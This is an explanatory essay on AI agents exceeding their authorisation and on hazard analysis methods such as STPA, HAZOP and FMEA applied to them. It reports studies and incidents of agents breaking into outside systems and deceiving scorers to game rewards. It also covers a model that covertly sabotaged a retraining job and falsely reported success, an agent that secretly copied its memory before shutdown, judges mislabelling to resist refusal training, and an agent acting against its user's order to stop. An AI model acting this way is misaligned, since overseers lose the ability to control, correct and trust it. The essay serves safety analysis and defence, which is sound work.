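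Circumventing restrictions had the highest rate in the card's chart, at 0.251%, about thirteen times the rate for destructive actions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* presents this as one coding task in 400, although OpenAI graded final turns rather than whole tasks. OpenAI suspects that the increase comes partly from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, the settings that let a model write the most working text before it acts. System prompts that stress persistence can make the problem worse.

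Agents can exceed their authorisation under ordinary working conditions. Zhang and colleagues built 87 pairs of tasks, each with one version containing a malicious instruction from a third party and another containing an everyday pressure, such as a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 23.5% of runs under everyday pressure and 17.6% under malicious instructions. The prospect of direct harm did not reliably make them more careful. In another 91 pairs, which varied whether the unauthorised action would do such harm, the rate was 17.9% when it would and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

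Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents that ask may be more cautious anyway. The simulated user also always knew where the boundary was, and real users often don't. Investigators can test for overreach by giving the agent an easy, permitted way past the obstacle and checking whether the agent uses it.

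When Anthropic investigated break-ins by Claude, it found two recurring problems. One was recklessness, a severe form of overreach in which Claude was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Biased reasoning makes recklessness harder to recognise, because if the agent has written that its target is simulated, its actions can look like an innocent mistake, even when the evidence it had suggested the target was real.

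### Reward hacking that training reinforced

Reward hacking can begin during training, months before the agent receives a given task. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scorer rewards the successful attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the scorer checks only the result, it also rewards successes reached in ways the designers never intended.

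OpenAI found examples when it searched the training history of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, and could only send it inputs and compare the outputs. The agent found a weakness in the setup, reached the original program and copied it into its answer, and the scorer rewarded the copy. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no function for setting one. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, and received a reward after using them to change the time.

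In the second example, the model learned from its training environment to treat a missing function as a reason to look for more privileges. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but the scale of training makes it hard to catch them all, and designers sometimes want the model to find a clever shortcut. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

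Reward hacking resembles overreach until the agent can choose between serving the task and serving the score. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report by the outside investigators whom OpenAI invited, describes such a choice. In each ExploitGym task, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended weakness, so they put their effort into deceiving the scorer.

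As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the generated flags would have passed. They also concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems partly to get around a check that did not exist. No plausible reading of the task called for breaking in. This attention to the scorer is the sign of reward hacking, and an investigator can test for it by changing what the agent is told about scoring.

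Reward hacking also makes measurements of a model's abilities less reliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task, measured in human working time, GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate. Counting its cheating attempts as failures gave about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours with a very wide margin of error. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

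An agent's tendency to compromise systems outside its task depends on circumstances. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt from Codex, its coding product. This could reduce the tendency to less than 1% of its level under the lighter prompts used for research. Training had made the behaviour more likely but not inevitable. However, the prompt is still an administrative control, and OpenAI tested it on behaviour the company already knew about.

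### Persistence when a task has no solution

On 8 May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that was impossible because it required files from the internet, which the agent could not reach. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory but failed. Four days later, another agent that could not access a file left the first request for help in Artifactory.

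Many tasks in ExploitGym may also have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be solvable, but their share of the discussed tasks is too high to be a coincidence. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board.

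Zhang and colleagues found no such effect. Agents in their tests exceeded their authorisation in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. The results may differ because every task in these tests had a permitted solution and the researchers stopped each run after 35 turns or about five minutes. Extra effort may be dangerous only when the agent has run out of permitted ways to solve the task.

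One of their own examples fits this explanation. A user asked an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. The agent listed running processes, searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps. The task had a solution, but an agent that hasn't found the solution is in much the same position as one whose task has no solution.

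An operator can set an impossible task without noticing. Suppose the company with the cleanup agent tells it to cut the cloud bill by 30%, but unused machines account for only 10% of the spending. Once those are gone, the agent can reach the target only by deleting machines that somebody needs. To test for this cause, the company can make the task solvable or accept "I could not do this" as a valid result. If the agent then stays in bounds, the company should revise the target before modifying the agent.

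### Goals taken over from other agents

Agents that found the message board could receive work assignments there as well as technical help. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, that took on the role of organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Many recipients passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work from this organiser, either directly or through others. These figures are approximate because AI agents did much of the counting, and the investigators say those agents are often unreliable.

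The assignments were not always in the recipient's interest. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to produce information for the group. Most of these agents believed they had little to lose because they had already seen a generated flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. Agents also joined the attack on Hugging Face after recognising in their reasoning that it was out of scope.

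OpenAI traces the unauthorised communication between agents to training in which models learned to split up work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases agents improvised other channels when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this. Over one training run the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The models had learned that cooperating with other agents was rewarded, and they did so even when their operator meant to keep the agents apart.

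When an agent borrows a goal from another agent, it receives a message from that agent and then does work that doesn't advance its own task. Rerunning the agent without the message tests whether the message caused that work. It is important to do this before blaming the agent's instructions, because an agent that would have given up alone may continue once another agent offers it a plan.

### The agent's own objections

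Agents can also depart from their orders because the orders conflict with values they acquired in training. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for this in simulated deployments, where an AI auditor played the other people and supplied the tools' responses. They ran each main scenario 20 times per model.

In one scenario, an agent works for a team that plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected, but the project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post, and the job is due to run that night. In the trial that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the procedure's data file with zeros so that the job would finish normally but change nothing. It then reported that the job had completed successfully, and admitted the replacement only when the project lead asked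 directly which file the job had used.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it did in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many models interfered openly, for example by putting a hold on the job and telling the team. Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven. In 12 of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that the scenario might be a test, so it could behave differently in a real company. A model that never interfered in 20 runs could still do so at a rate as high as 16%, based on a 95% confidence interval.

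Lynch and colleagues isolated the cause better in an experiment with AI judges. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had complied. The correct answer was always "no". When the prompt explained that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt said instead that a "yes" would do this, the figure was 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the difference must come from what the label would be used for. Reversing the consequence in this way is the best available test of whether a model is acting on an objection.

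Clearer wording also helped here. After the researchers defined compliance more strictly, the Claude models gave wrong labels in only 6.7% to 23.3% of calls, and several refused to label instead. Even with an official option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls under the original definition. GPT-5.5's rate of wrong labels in the first experiment was 11.1%, much lower than that of most Claude models, but the transcripts concerned issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

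An agent that objects to an order can stay within its authorised scope by refusing openly. Operators need to distinguish this from an agent acting on its own decision instead. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 found signs that its user was cheating investors. In some runs it refused to help, but in one it wrote to the investors from the user's laptop after he had told it to stop. The agent could have been wrong about the fraud, and the user could not have taken the message back, though many people would sympathise with the warning.

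### Access as a means to almost any goal

Developers can look for and fix ambiguous wording and faulty rewards, but an older argument suggests that capable agents would seek access even without these causes. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, Omohundro argued that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines, because it could win more games if it kept running and had more computing power.

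Let *p* be an agent's chance of reaching its goal with the access it has, *q* its chance with more access, and *c* what it loses by getting that access, measured on the same scale. An agent that cares only about the goal has reason to seek access whenever *q* − *p* is greater than *c*. More access rarely makes a goal harder to reach, so *q* is usually at least as large as *p*, whatever the goal is. The agent also has reason to avoid interruption, which typically reduces its chance of success to zero. Bostrom added that an agent has reason to protect its present goal from change, since a future self with another goal would stop working towards this one.

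The main objection to this argument is that it assumes an ideal planner with a stable goal, which training may not produce. A language model's aims can vary with its prompt, and the message board shows that agents can pick up new ones from strangers. Developers also don't choose goals at random. If training has taught a model to weigh heavily against exceeding its authorisation, then *c* is large and the comparison favours staying within it. Omohundro allowed for this, since he described tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. The argument therefore helps identify situations where agents will be under pressure to exceed their authorisation, but it can't be used to estimate how often they will do so.

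The comparison does fit the Artifactory attacks well. Administrator rights, internet access and other people's credentials were useful for almost any attempt to get a passing score, though obtaining them was not part of the ExploitGym tasks. The comparison also predicts that agents will seek access mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve, where *p* is close to zero and they have the most to gain. OpenAI's 93% figure fits this pattern.

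However, the agents could have been repeating a habit from training, where OpenAI had rewarded models for probing their environment, without any general reasoning about means and ends. The Hugging Face attack therefore can't settle which explanation is right. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see agents seek access in a setting where training had never rewarded it.

Evidence that agents avoid interruption is weaker. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini was told to accept a shutdown gracefully, but it copied its memory files to a public repository before complying. When the operator asked it to remove the copy, it made a secret one. The researchers had written this scenario to look for such behaviour. The judges' wrong labels offer some support for Bostrom's point about protecting goals, since Opus 4.8 sometimes described the correct label as a way of training future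 versions of itself. Other judges objected to training AI models in general, which has less to do with self-protection.

The argument does not explain what happened to Yue's inbox or the three wrong virtual machines, because the agents gained no access and avoided no interruption. An operator who prepared only for power-seeking agents would miss such cases, which may well be more common than power-seeking in ordinary office work.

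### Rates that measure different things

The published rates range from a few thousandths of a percent to more than 50%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers counted and where they looked.

| Source | What counts as one case | Where the cases came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The final turn of a simulated coding session | Openings of real sessions inside OpenAI | 0.019% destructive at grade 3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.003% for GPT-5.5 |
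| Zhang and colleagues | A whole run of up to 35 turns | Tasks built from 44 documented overreaches, with pressure included | 19.2% with an unauthorised action |
| Lynch and colleagues | A whole simulated deployment | Scenarios that the researchers searched for because they produce failures | 0 to 11 covert sabotages in 20 runs, depending on the model |

Zhang and colleagues, at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, report a rate about a thousand times OpenAI's rate for destructive actions. OpenAI's rate is per turn and theirs is per run, but this explains only a little of the gap. If every turn in a 35-turn run carried a 0.019% chance of a destructive action, about 0.7% of runs would contain one. The definitions differ much more. OpenAI counts destructive actions that users would strongly object to, while Zhang and colleagues also count harmless ones, such as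 archiving an unimportant email. They may still undercount, because their judge checks only for the unauthorised actions they listed in advance for each task.

The rate also varied widely, from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, effort setting and harness. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. A rate therefore applies to a model in a particular harness doing particular tasks, and an operator who changes the harness can't assume the rate will stay the same.

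Searching for failures affects the numbers even more. If researchers try many scenarios and keep those in which a model misbehaves, the rate they report shows that the failure can recur, but not how often users will encounter it. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario largely against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn against ranking models by their results because other models might fail just as often in scenarios developed against those models. *SNARE* (2026) generates scenarios specifically to get coding agents to overreach, and reports a rate of 19.51%. That nearly matches the 19.2% reported by Zhang and colleagues, but the designs are so different that the agreement is probably a coincidence.

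Comparisons within a study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies, because researchers can hold the scenarios fixed and change one thing. This is how OpenAI showed that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves more than GPT-5.5, and how Qu and colleagues showed the effect of a missing sentence. Even OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly from one system card to the next, because its severity grades have changed.

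The company with the cleanup agent can't use any of these rates to predict its own. For its 10,000 deletion calls a year, OpenAI's rate would give about two destructive actions, and the rate from Zhang and colleagues would give 1,920. The company would get a better estimate by replaying its past jobs against a copy of its cloud account and counting the unauthorised deletions. At a rate of 0.019%, it would have to replay more than 5,000 deletion calls to expect even one unauthorised deletion.

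## Analysing hazards before deployment

If the company with the cleanup agent replays old jobs, it will find only the failures those jobs provoke. Engineers in hazardous industries also use hazard analysis, which means looking for failures on paper before a plant starts up. Some methods start from the parts of a system, or the flows between them, and trace what happens when one goes wrong. Others start from the losses people want to avoid and trace them back to the decisions that could cause them.

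### Starting from parts and flows

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through a system's components one at a time and records how each could fail, why, with what effect, and what would prevent it. An extended version ranks the failures by severity and probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this version to the training that is supposed to align a model with its developers' wishes. The failure it considers is that the model learns to deceive, because training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the probability as "low but non-zero". An engineer could estimate a pump's probability of failure more precisely by counting how often similar pumps have failed, but nobody has such a count for deceptive models. However, the analyst can leave out the ranking, and *From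 nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes FMEA among the methods that work without probabilities.

FMEA is more useful for the ordinary software around a model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version called AI-FMEA, which covers tools that time out or change their interface as well as failures in an agent's planning. For the cleanup agent, one entry would be the service that reports how busy each machine is. If the service stops reporting and the harness passes on the missing figure as zero, a busy machine looks idle and the agent deletes it.

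A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method chemical engineers developed for process plants, looks for ways a process could deviate from its designers' intent. A team takes one section of the plant, states what should happen there, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to find possible deviations. For the cleanup agent, a team can apply the same words to the list of machines that passes from the decision to the deletion. "More" would mean that the agent also deletes machines missing from the list. "Other than" would mean that it deletes different machines instead, as GPT-5.6 Sol did at OpenAI.

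General weaknesses of AI can also serve as guide words. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) calls them "deviation classes" and gives the example of distributional shift, when a model operates in conditions unlike those in its training. A team assessing a self-driving car would make this specific by asking which differences between French and German roads could put the car on an unsafe path.

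Both methods can miss an important kind of accident, in which no part fails and nothing deviates from the specification. Suppose the company defines an unused machine as one that has been idle for 30 days, and the machine that runs the quarterly accounts has been idle for 60. The usage figures are right, the agent applies the definition correctly, and the cloud service deletes the machine the agent named, so the company loses its accounts. An experienced HAZOP team might think of this, but the guide words wouldn't lead them to it.

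### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when every device works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one such accident, which brought the Washington state ferries to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and nobody could drive the cars off until enough tow trucks arrived.

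The Mars Polar Lander was a more expensive case. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Engineers expected the sensors to also give a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

The theory behind STPA, called STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It sends commands to a process, receives feedback, and chooses its next command using a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process. The lander's process model was wrong about whether it had landed. *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024) recommends that engineers shift their focus from making components more reliable to enforcing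 constraints on how the whole system behaves.

Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* teaches the method with a chemical reactor. A toxic catalyst flows in, the reaction produces heat and pressure, and water cools the reactor. The losses are economic loss and deaths from exposure to the chemical. The hazards are that the toxic chemical escapes and that the plant can't make its product. Opening the catalyst valve is safe only when cooling water is flowing, so an analyst has to judge each command in context.

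Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods did, and many more, at a lower cost. They are the method's main promoters, so this claim needs independent support. An MIT publication list includes a blind comparison with HAZOP and a 2024 evaluation with aviation authorities, but Thomas is an author of both. The narrower claim that STPA directs attention to accidents without failures is easier to accept, since the ferry and the lander show that such accidents happen.

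### STPA on the cleanup agent

The company first lists the losses it can't accept: losing work that somebody needs, cutting off a service to its customers, and continuing to pay for machines that nobody uses. It includes the third because an agent could avoid the first two by never deleting anything.

Next come the hazards. The company can't control when a customer will need a machine, but it can avoid these five states:

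- The agent's credential can delete things outside its task.
- A machine that somebody needs counts as unused.
- A machine has no separate backup when the agent deletes it.
- The agent can delete machines faster than a person can notice and stop it.
- Unused machines keep running.

The company then draws a diagram of who controls whom. At the top, the head of engineering sets policy for the platform team, which runs the cloud account. The head of engineering receives the bill and incident reports in return. The platform team writes the agent's instructions, issues its credential, and starts or stops it. In return, the team receives a weekly summary that the agent writes. The agent sends deletion calls through the harness to the cloud service, which deletes the machines and sends usage figures back to the agent. The company's engineers create and use the machines, but no line in the diagram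 connects the engineers to the agent.

The diagram already shows two problems. The agent can tell how busy a machine is, but not whether anyone needs it. The platform team also has no source of information about the agent's actions other than the agent itself.

The next step is to take each command in the diagram and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "delete this machine", they are:

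- **Not giving the command.** The agent leaves an unused machine running.
- **Giving the command.** The agent deletes the machine that runs the accounts.
- **Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The agent deletes a machine before its backup has finished, or hours after checking it, when an engineer has started using it again.
- **Stopping too soon or continuing too long.** A single deletion has no duration, but a clean-up run does. The agent might keep deleting after the platform team has cancelled the run.

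The same questions apply to the platform team's command to stop the agent, where timing matters most. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to analyse a generic coding agent inside an AI company. In the documents that give a figure, a person reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. If the cleanup agent makes a day's 27 deletions in one batch, ten seconds apart, it finishes within four and a half minutes, long before such a review.

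Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could come about, or how a safe command could still end badly. Thomas divides them into four classes, and the cleanup agent could produce an example of each:

- The controller has correct feedback but decides badly. The agent sees that the accounts machine has been idle for 60 days and applies a 30-day rule.
- The feedback is wrong or late. The usage service has stopped reporting, and the harness shows a zero.
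- The controller gives the right command, but it doesn't take effect. The platform team withdraws the agent's permission, but a credential issued earlier still works for an hour.
- The command arrives, but the process responds unexpectedly. The agent deletes a storage volume and the backups go with it, as happened at PocketOS.

Inverting these scenarios produces constraints. A programmer can't enforce "never delete a machine that somebody needs", because no record shows who needs what, so the company has to use something it can check, such as how long a machine has stayed switched off. If the agent must switch a machine off and wait 100 days before deleting it, the quarterly accounts will come due during the wait and someone will notice that the machine is off. The accounts may be late, but they will survive. Requiring 30 minutes between deletions would still allow 48 a day, which is more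 than the agent needs.

| What could go wrong | Constraint | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| A machine looks unused but runs once a quarter | The machine must stay off for 100 days before deletion | The cloud service's record of when the machine last ran |
| Missing usage data looks like zero use | The agent may switch off a machine only if the data is complete | A usage figure exists for each of the past 30 days |
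| An engineer returns to a machine after the agent has listed it | The agent may act only on current information | The machine is still off immediately before deletion |
| A deletion removes the only backup | A separate backup must exist first | A completed backup, newer than the machine's last run, in an account the agent can't reach |
| A batch finishes before anyone can stop it | Deletions must be at least 30 minutes apart | The time of the previous deletion |
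| The agent continues after the team cancels a run | Permission must end immediately | A stop setting that only the team can change, read before every call |
| The agent overlooks unused machines | The team must hear about them | A weekly list from the cloud service of machines idle for over 30 days |

### What published studies found

Researchers applying STPA to AI have mostly studied loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a 2025 study, Simon Mylius used STPA to analyse a coding agent that might insert backdoors into a developer's software, and found that the method could identify causes that less structured methods may miss (cited in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*).

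Barrett and colleagues added a set of prompts for the last step, the search for scenarios. They went round the control loop and collected ways in which an AI system could cause trouble at each point:

- **The controller's decisions.** People may know that they should switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so. They may also relax a rule because no accident has happened yet, or react too slowly.
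- **The controller's process model.** People may underestimate what the system can do, or trust tests in which it behaved well only because it recognised them as tests.
- **The controlled process.** The AI may pursue goals of its own. It may also understand the designers' aims better than the controller does, and refuse a command because obeying would be dangerous.
- **The channels between them.** The AI may send back false information, or treat a genuine order as coming from an impostor.

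They tried the prompts on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an agent to find bomb threats in private chats. One unsafe action they identified was staff putting a faulty agent back into service after coming to believe it was safe. OpenAI did much the same seven months later, when it restarted its ExploitGym tests.

The study shows that analysts can use the prompts, but not that they find more hazards with them than with other methods, because the case is invented and the researchers didn't compare their framework with any other. The study also leaves out interactions between several agents, so its prompts offer little help with the message board that OpenAI's agents built.

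Carlucci and colleagues decided against FMEA because it examines how single components fail rather than how they interact, and against HAZOP because it assumes a process with a clear design intent rather than an adversary. They combined STPA with two related methods, one of which looks for gaps in written plans. They applied it to the safety frameworks and related documents that AI companies publish. These plans described access controls and monitoring in some detail and named someone who could allow a model to be deployed before its audit was complete, but they did not specify who could pause or restrict a model.

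The researchers caution that such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. After the Hugging Face attack, however, OpenAI promised clearer rules on stopping a run, so the gap there was probably not just in its documents.

### Organisations as part of the system

The third method Carlucci and colleagues used, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is meant to find ways that ordinary work can weaken good controls even when nothing fails. For example, a company might upgrade its model overnight while its monitoring and limits still suit the old one. The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it kept giving newer models open internet access. An agent might also explain its code to the person reviewing it, and even a careful reviewer may then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

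Such findings belong to sociotechnical accident analysis, which treats people, rules and incentives as parts of the system that failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on the Challenger explosion of 1986. A rubber seal failed in the cold, but some people at NASA and its contractors already knew that it could. To explain why their knowledge didn't stop the launch, Kroll and colleagues point to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to accept warning signs as normal.

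They also describe how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX by citing its good record in a military tanker. The system worked differently in the MAX, pilots did not learn of key differences, and fatal accidents followed. A company that chooses an agent by its test scores could make the same mistake, because a good record in one setting may not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent's rate of overreach can change with its harness.

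Leveson's group has a companion method, CAST, for use after accidents. Investigators using it try to explain why an unsafe decision looked reasonable at the time. OpenAI's decision to continue after the alert of 27 June would be a suitable case. Kroll and colleagues reject speculation about future AI catastrophes as a distraction from such analysis, but Barrett and Carlucci show that people who worry about loss of control can use the same tools.

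### From hazards to tool rules

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use STPA to write rules that software can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with tools for listing events, changing events and sending email. A user books an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues about the appointment to explain the change.

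The researchers start by identifying the people involved and what each of them values. The user values privacy and colleagues value prompt news, so the losses to prevent are leaks and delays. This gives two requirements, that emails must leave out private information and that every change must lead to a notice. A program can't check requirements this loosely worded, so the researchers make them more exact. Event details, and any information derived from them, must be kept from anyone who isn't attending, so no email may include them unless its recipient is an attendee. Each call that changes an event must lead directly to one email for each attendee.

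Software outside the agent then blocks some calls, requires others, lets safe ones through and asks the user about doubtful ones. Rules meant to prevent different losses can conflict. A cautious developer might block every email once the agent has read the calendar, but then the agent couldn't send the notices that another rule requires.

Doshi and colleagues tested a formal model of the rules with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and under the rules the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell people. This is stronger evidence than a run of successful tests, but it concerns a model of the agent rather than a working product. The result also depends on correct labels, since the rules won't prevent the leak if the calendar marks the medical appointment as public.

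Hazard analysis takes a lot of work, so researchers increasingly give part of it to language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that doing so could make hazard analysis routine for ordinary software teams. Carlucci and colleagues had a model generate about 250 scenarios, checked them, and then had a second instance group them into 35 types. They warn that the model may have skewed the selection and that the list may be incomplete.

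*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs STPA. It sets out 21 principles for the analyses the tool writes and eight for the system around the tool, and links each principle to the place in the code that enforces it. Part of the evidence comes from running the tool on its own design, so an outside analyst could still find something the tool missed.

### Where the transfer strains

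*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers can check a fully predictable program by examining every action it could take in every state, but they can't do this for an agent built on a generative model because nobody can list everything it might do. The safety engineer replies that STPA doesn't need such a list, only the commands that cross a boundary. The cleanup agent has only a few of those, however many lines of reasoning lead to them. Doshi and colleagues recommend narrow agents for much the same reason, since developers can state precise requirements for them.

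This reply works less well for coding agents. The table by Carlucci and colleagues has a single entry for "execute shell commands", although a shell (a command line) lets an agent do almost anything its computer can do. The table lists the unsafe version as running commands "that exceed scope of assigned task", which is accurate but too vague for a programmer to turn into a check. An operator can replace the shell with specific tools, or widen the analysis to cover what the computer itself can reach.

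A small change in input can also greatly change an agent's behaviour. Engineers normally rely on small changes having small effects, because they can then infer the cases in between from a few tests. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Component Testing* that an agent may act differently even when it starts twice from the same state. Bellay and colleagues answer that critical systems already depend on people, whose errors are also unavoidable but can be managed. They propose improving the system around the agent as well as the agent itself, as safety engineers already do with people. For example, a 30-minute gap between deletions limits the damage whatever wording led the agent to delete.

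The comparison with people has limits. Barrett and colleagues note that AI may differ from humans in speed and in how widely it can deceive. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas people on a team would probably make different ones. A company that adds a second agent to check the first should therefore rely on it less than it would on a second person.

The hardest problem is that an agent, unlike a reactor, can form beliefs about its controllers. According to the public documents used by Carlucci and colleagues, internal coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards. An agent's beliefs can matter even when they are wrong. The ExploitGym agents, for example, worked to deceive a check that OpenAI had apparently never built.

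Safety engineers reply that human workers also form beliefs about their managers. Barrett and colleagues point out that analysts have used STPA on organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of people who collectively know far more than the executive does. Analysts treat false feedback as an ordinary scenario and look for a source of feedback that the controlled party can't alter. The company with the cleanup agent, for example, can give the platform team the cloud service's deletion log instead of the agent's weekly summary.

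Functional resonance analysis assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent deliberately evading its monitors would violate this assumption. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether STPA would work for AI far more capable than people, because an effective control structure might not exist. They argue that trying to draw one would still be useful, because it could show designers that they shouldn't build the system.

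## Choosing between removing a hazard and controlling it

The company wrote every constraint in its table on the assumption that an agent will be deleting machines. Accident investigators can also take a task for granted. In an example from Safety+Health, a magazine for safety professionals, a worker has an accident while taking a sample and escapes serious injury. The investigators look at training, protective equipment and the sampling station, but may not ask whether the worker needed to take the sample at all. Workplace safety has a standard order for such questions, which starts with whether the hazard can be removed.

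### The order and the reason for it

NIOSH ranks five kinds of measure. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for example by changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as using plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink. Engineering controls leave the hazard in place but keep it away from workers with barriers or ventilation. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or rest breaks. Personal protective equipment, such as a respirator, comes last because a worker who relies on it has no other protection from the hazard.

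The order reflects how much each control depends on people continuing to use or maintain it correctly. Once a solvent is removed from the building, nobody there can inhale it. A ventilation hood protects everyone near it as long as somebody maintains it, but a respirator protects only the worker who wears it properly on every shift. Protective equipment can look cheap but become expensive because it requires continuing effort. Elimination and substitution are often hard to introduce once a process is running, though NIOSH notes that they may be cheap and simple while it is still being designed.

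Chemical engineers call a plant inherently safer when its designers have removed or reduced a hazard instead of adding equipment to contain it. Trevor Kletz, the British engineer who promoted the idea from the 1970s, summed it up as "what you don't have, can't leak". Designers can keep less of a dangerous substance on site, replace it, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that operators have fewer chances to make mistakes. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies Nancy Leveson's lessons to AI, similarly puts eliminating hazards from the whole system ahead of making each component reliable.

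### The same levels for an agent

Researchers at MIT extracted 831 proposed AI safety mitigations from 13 documents and sorted them into four categories by type, but the categories don't show which measures to try first. The workplace hierarchy of controls could provide that order. In *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, Wayne applied it to an outage he had caused as a junior developer, though he warned that software differs from a physical workplace. The hierarchy translates to agents as follows.

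| Level | For agents in general | For the cleanup agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Don't use an agent for the task | Engineers delete their own machines when a test ends |
| Substitution | Use a fixed script, or an agent that only advises | A script deletes each test machine on a date its creator chose, or the agent only lists machines that look unused |
| Engineering controls | Restrict what the agent can do | The agent's credential can't delete production machines or backups |
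| Administrative controls | Instruct the agent and the people around it | The prompt forbids deleting production machines |
| Personal protection | Prepare the people whom the agent might harm | Engineers keep copies of their work elsewhere and know how to restore them |

Not using an agent removes its hazards, but someone still has to do the job. Engineers also delete the wrong machines or forget to delete any, and the company's bill originally grew because they forgot. Elimination can also be temporary. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the model that had led the attack and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs.

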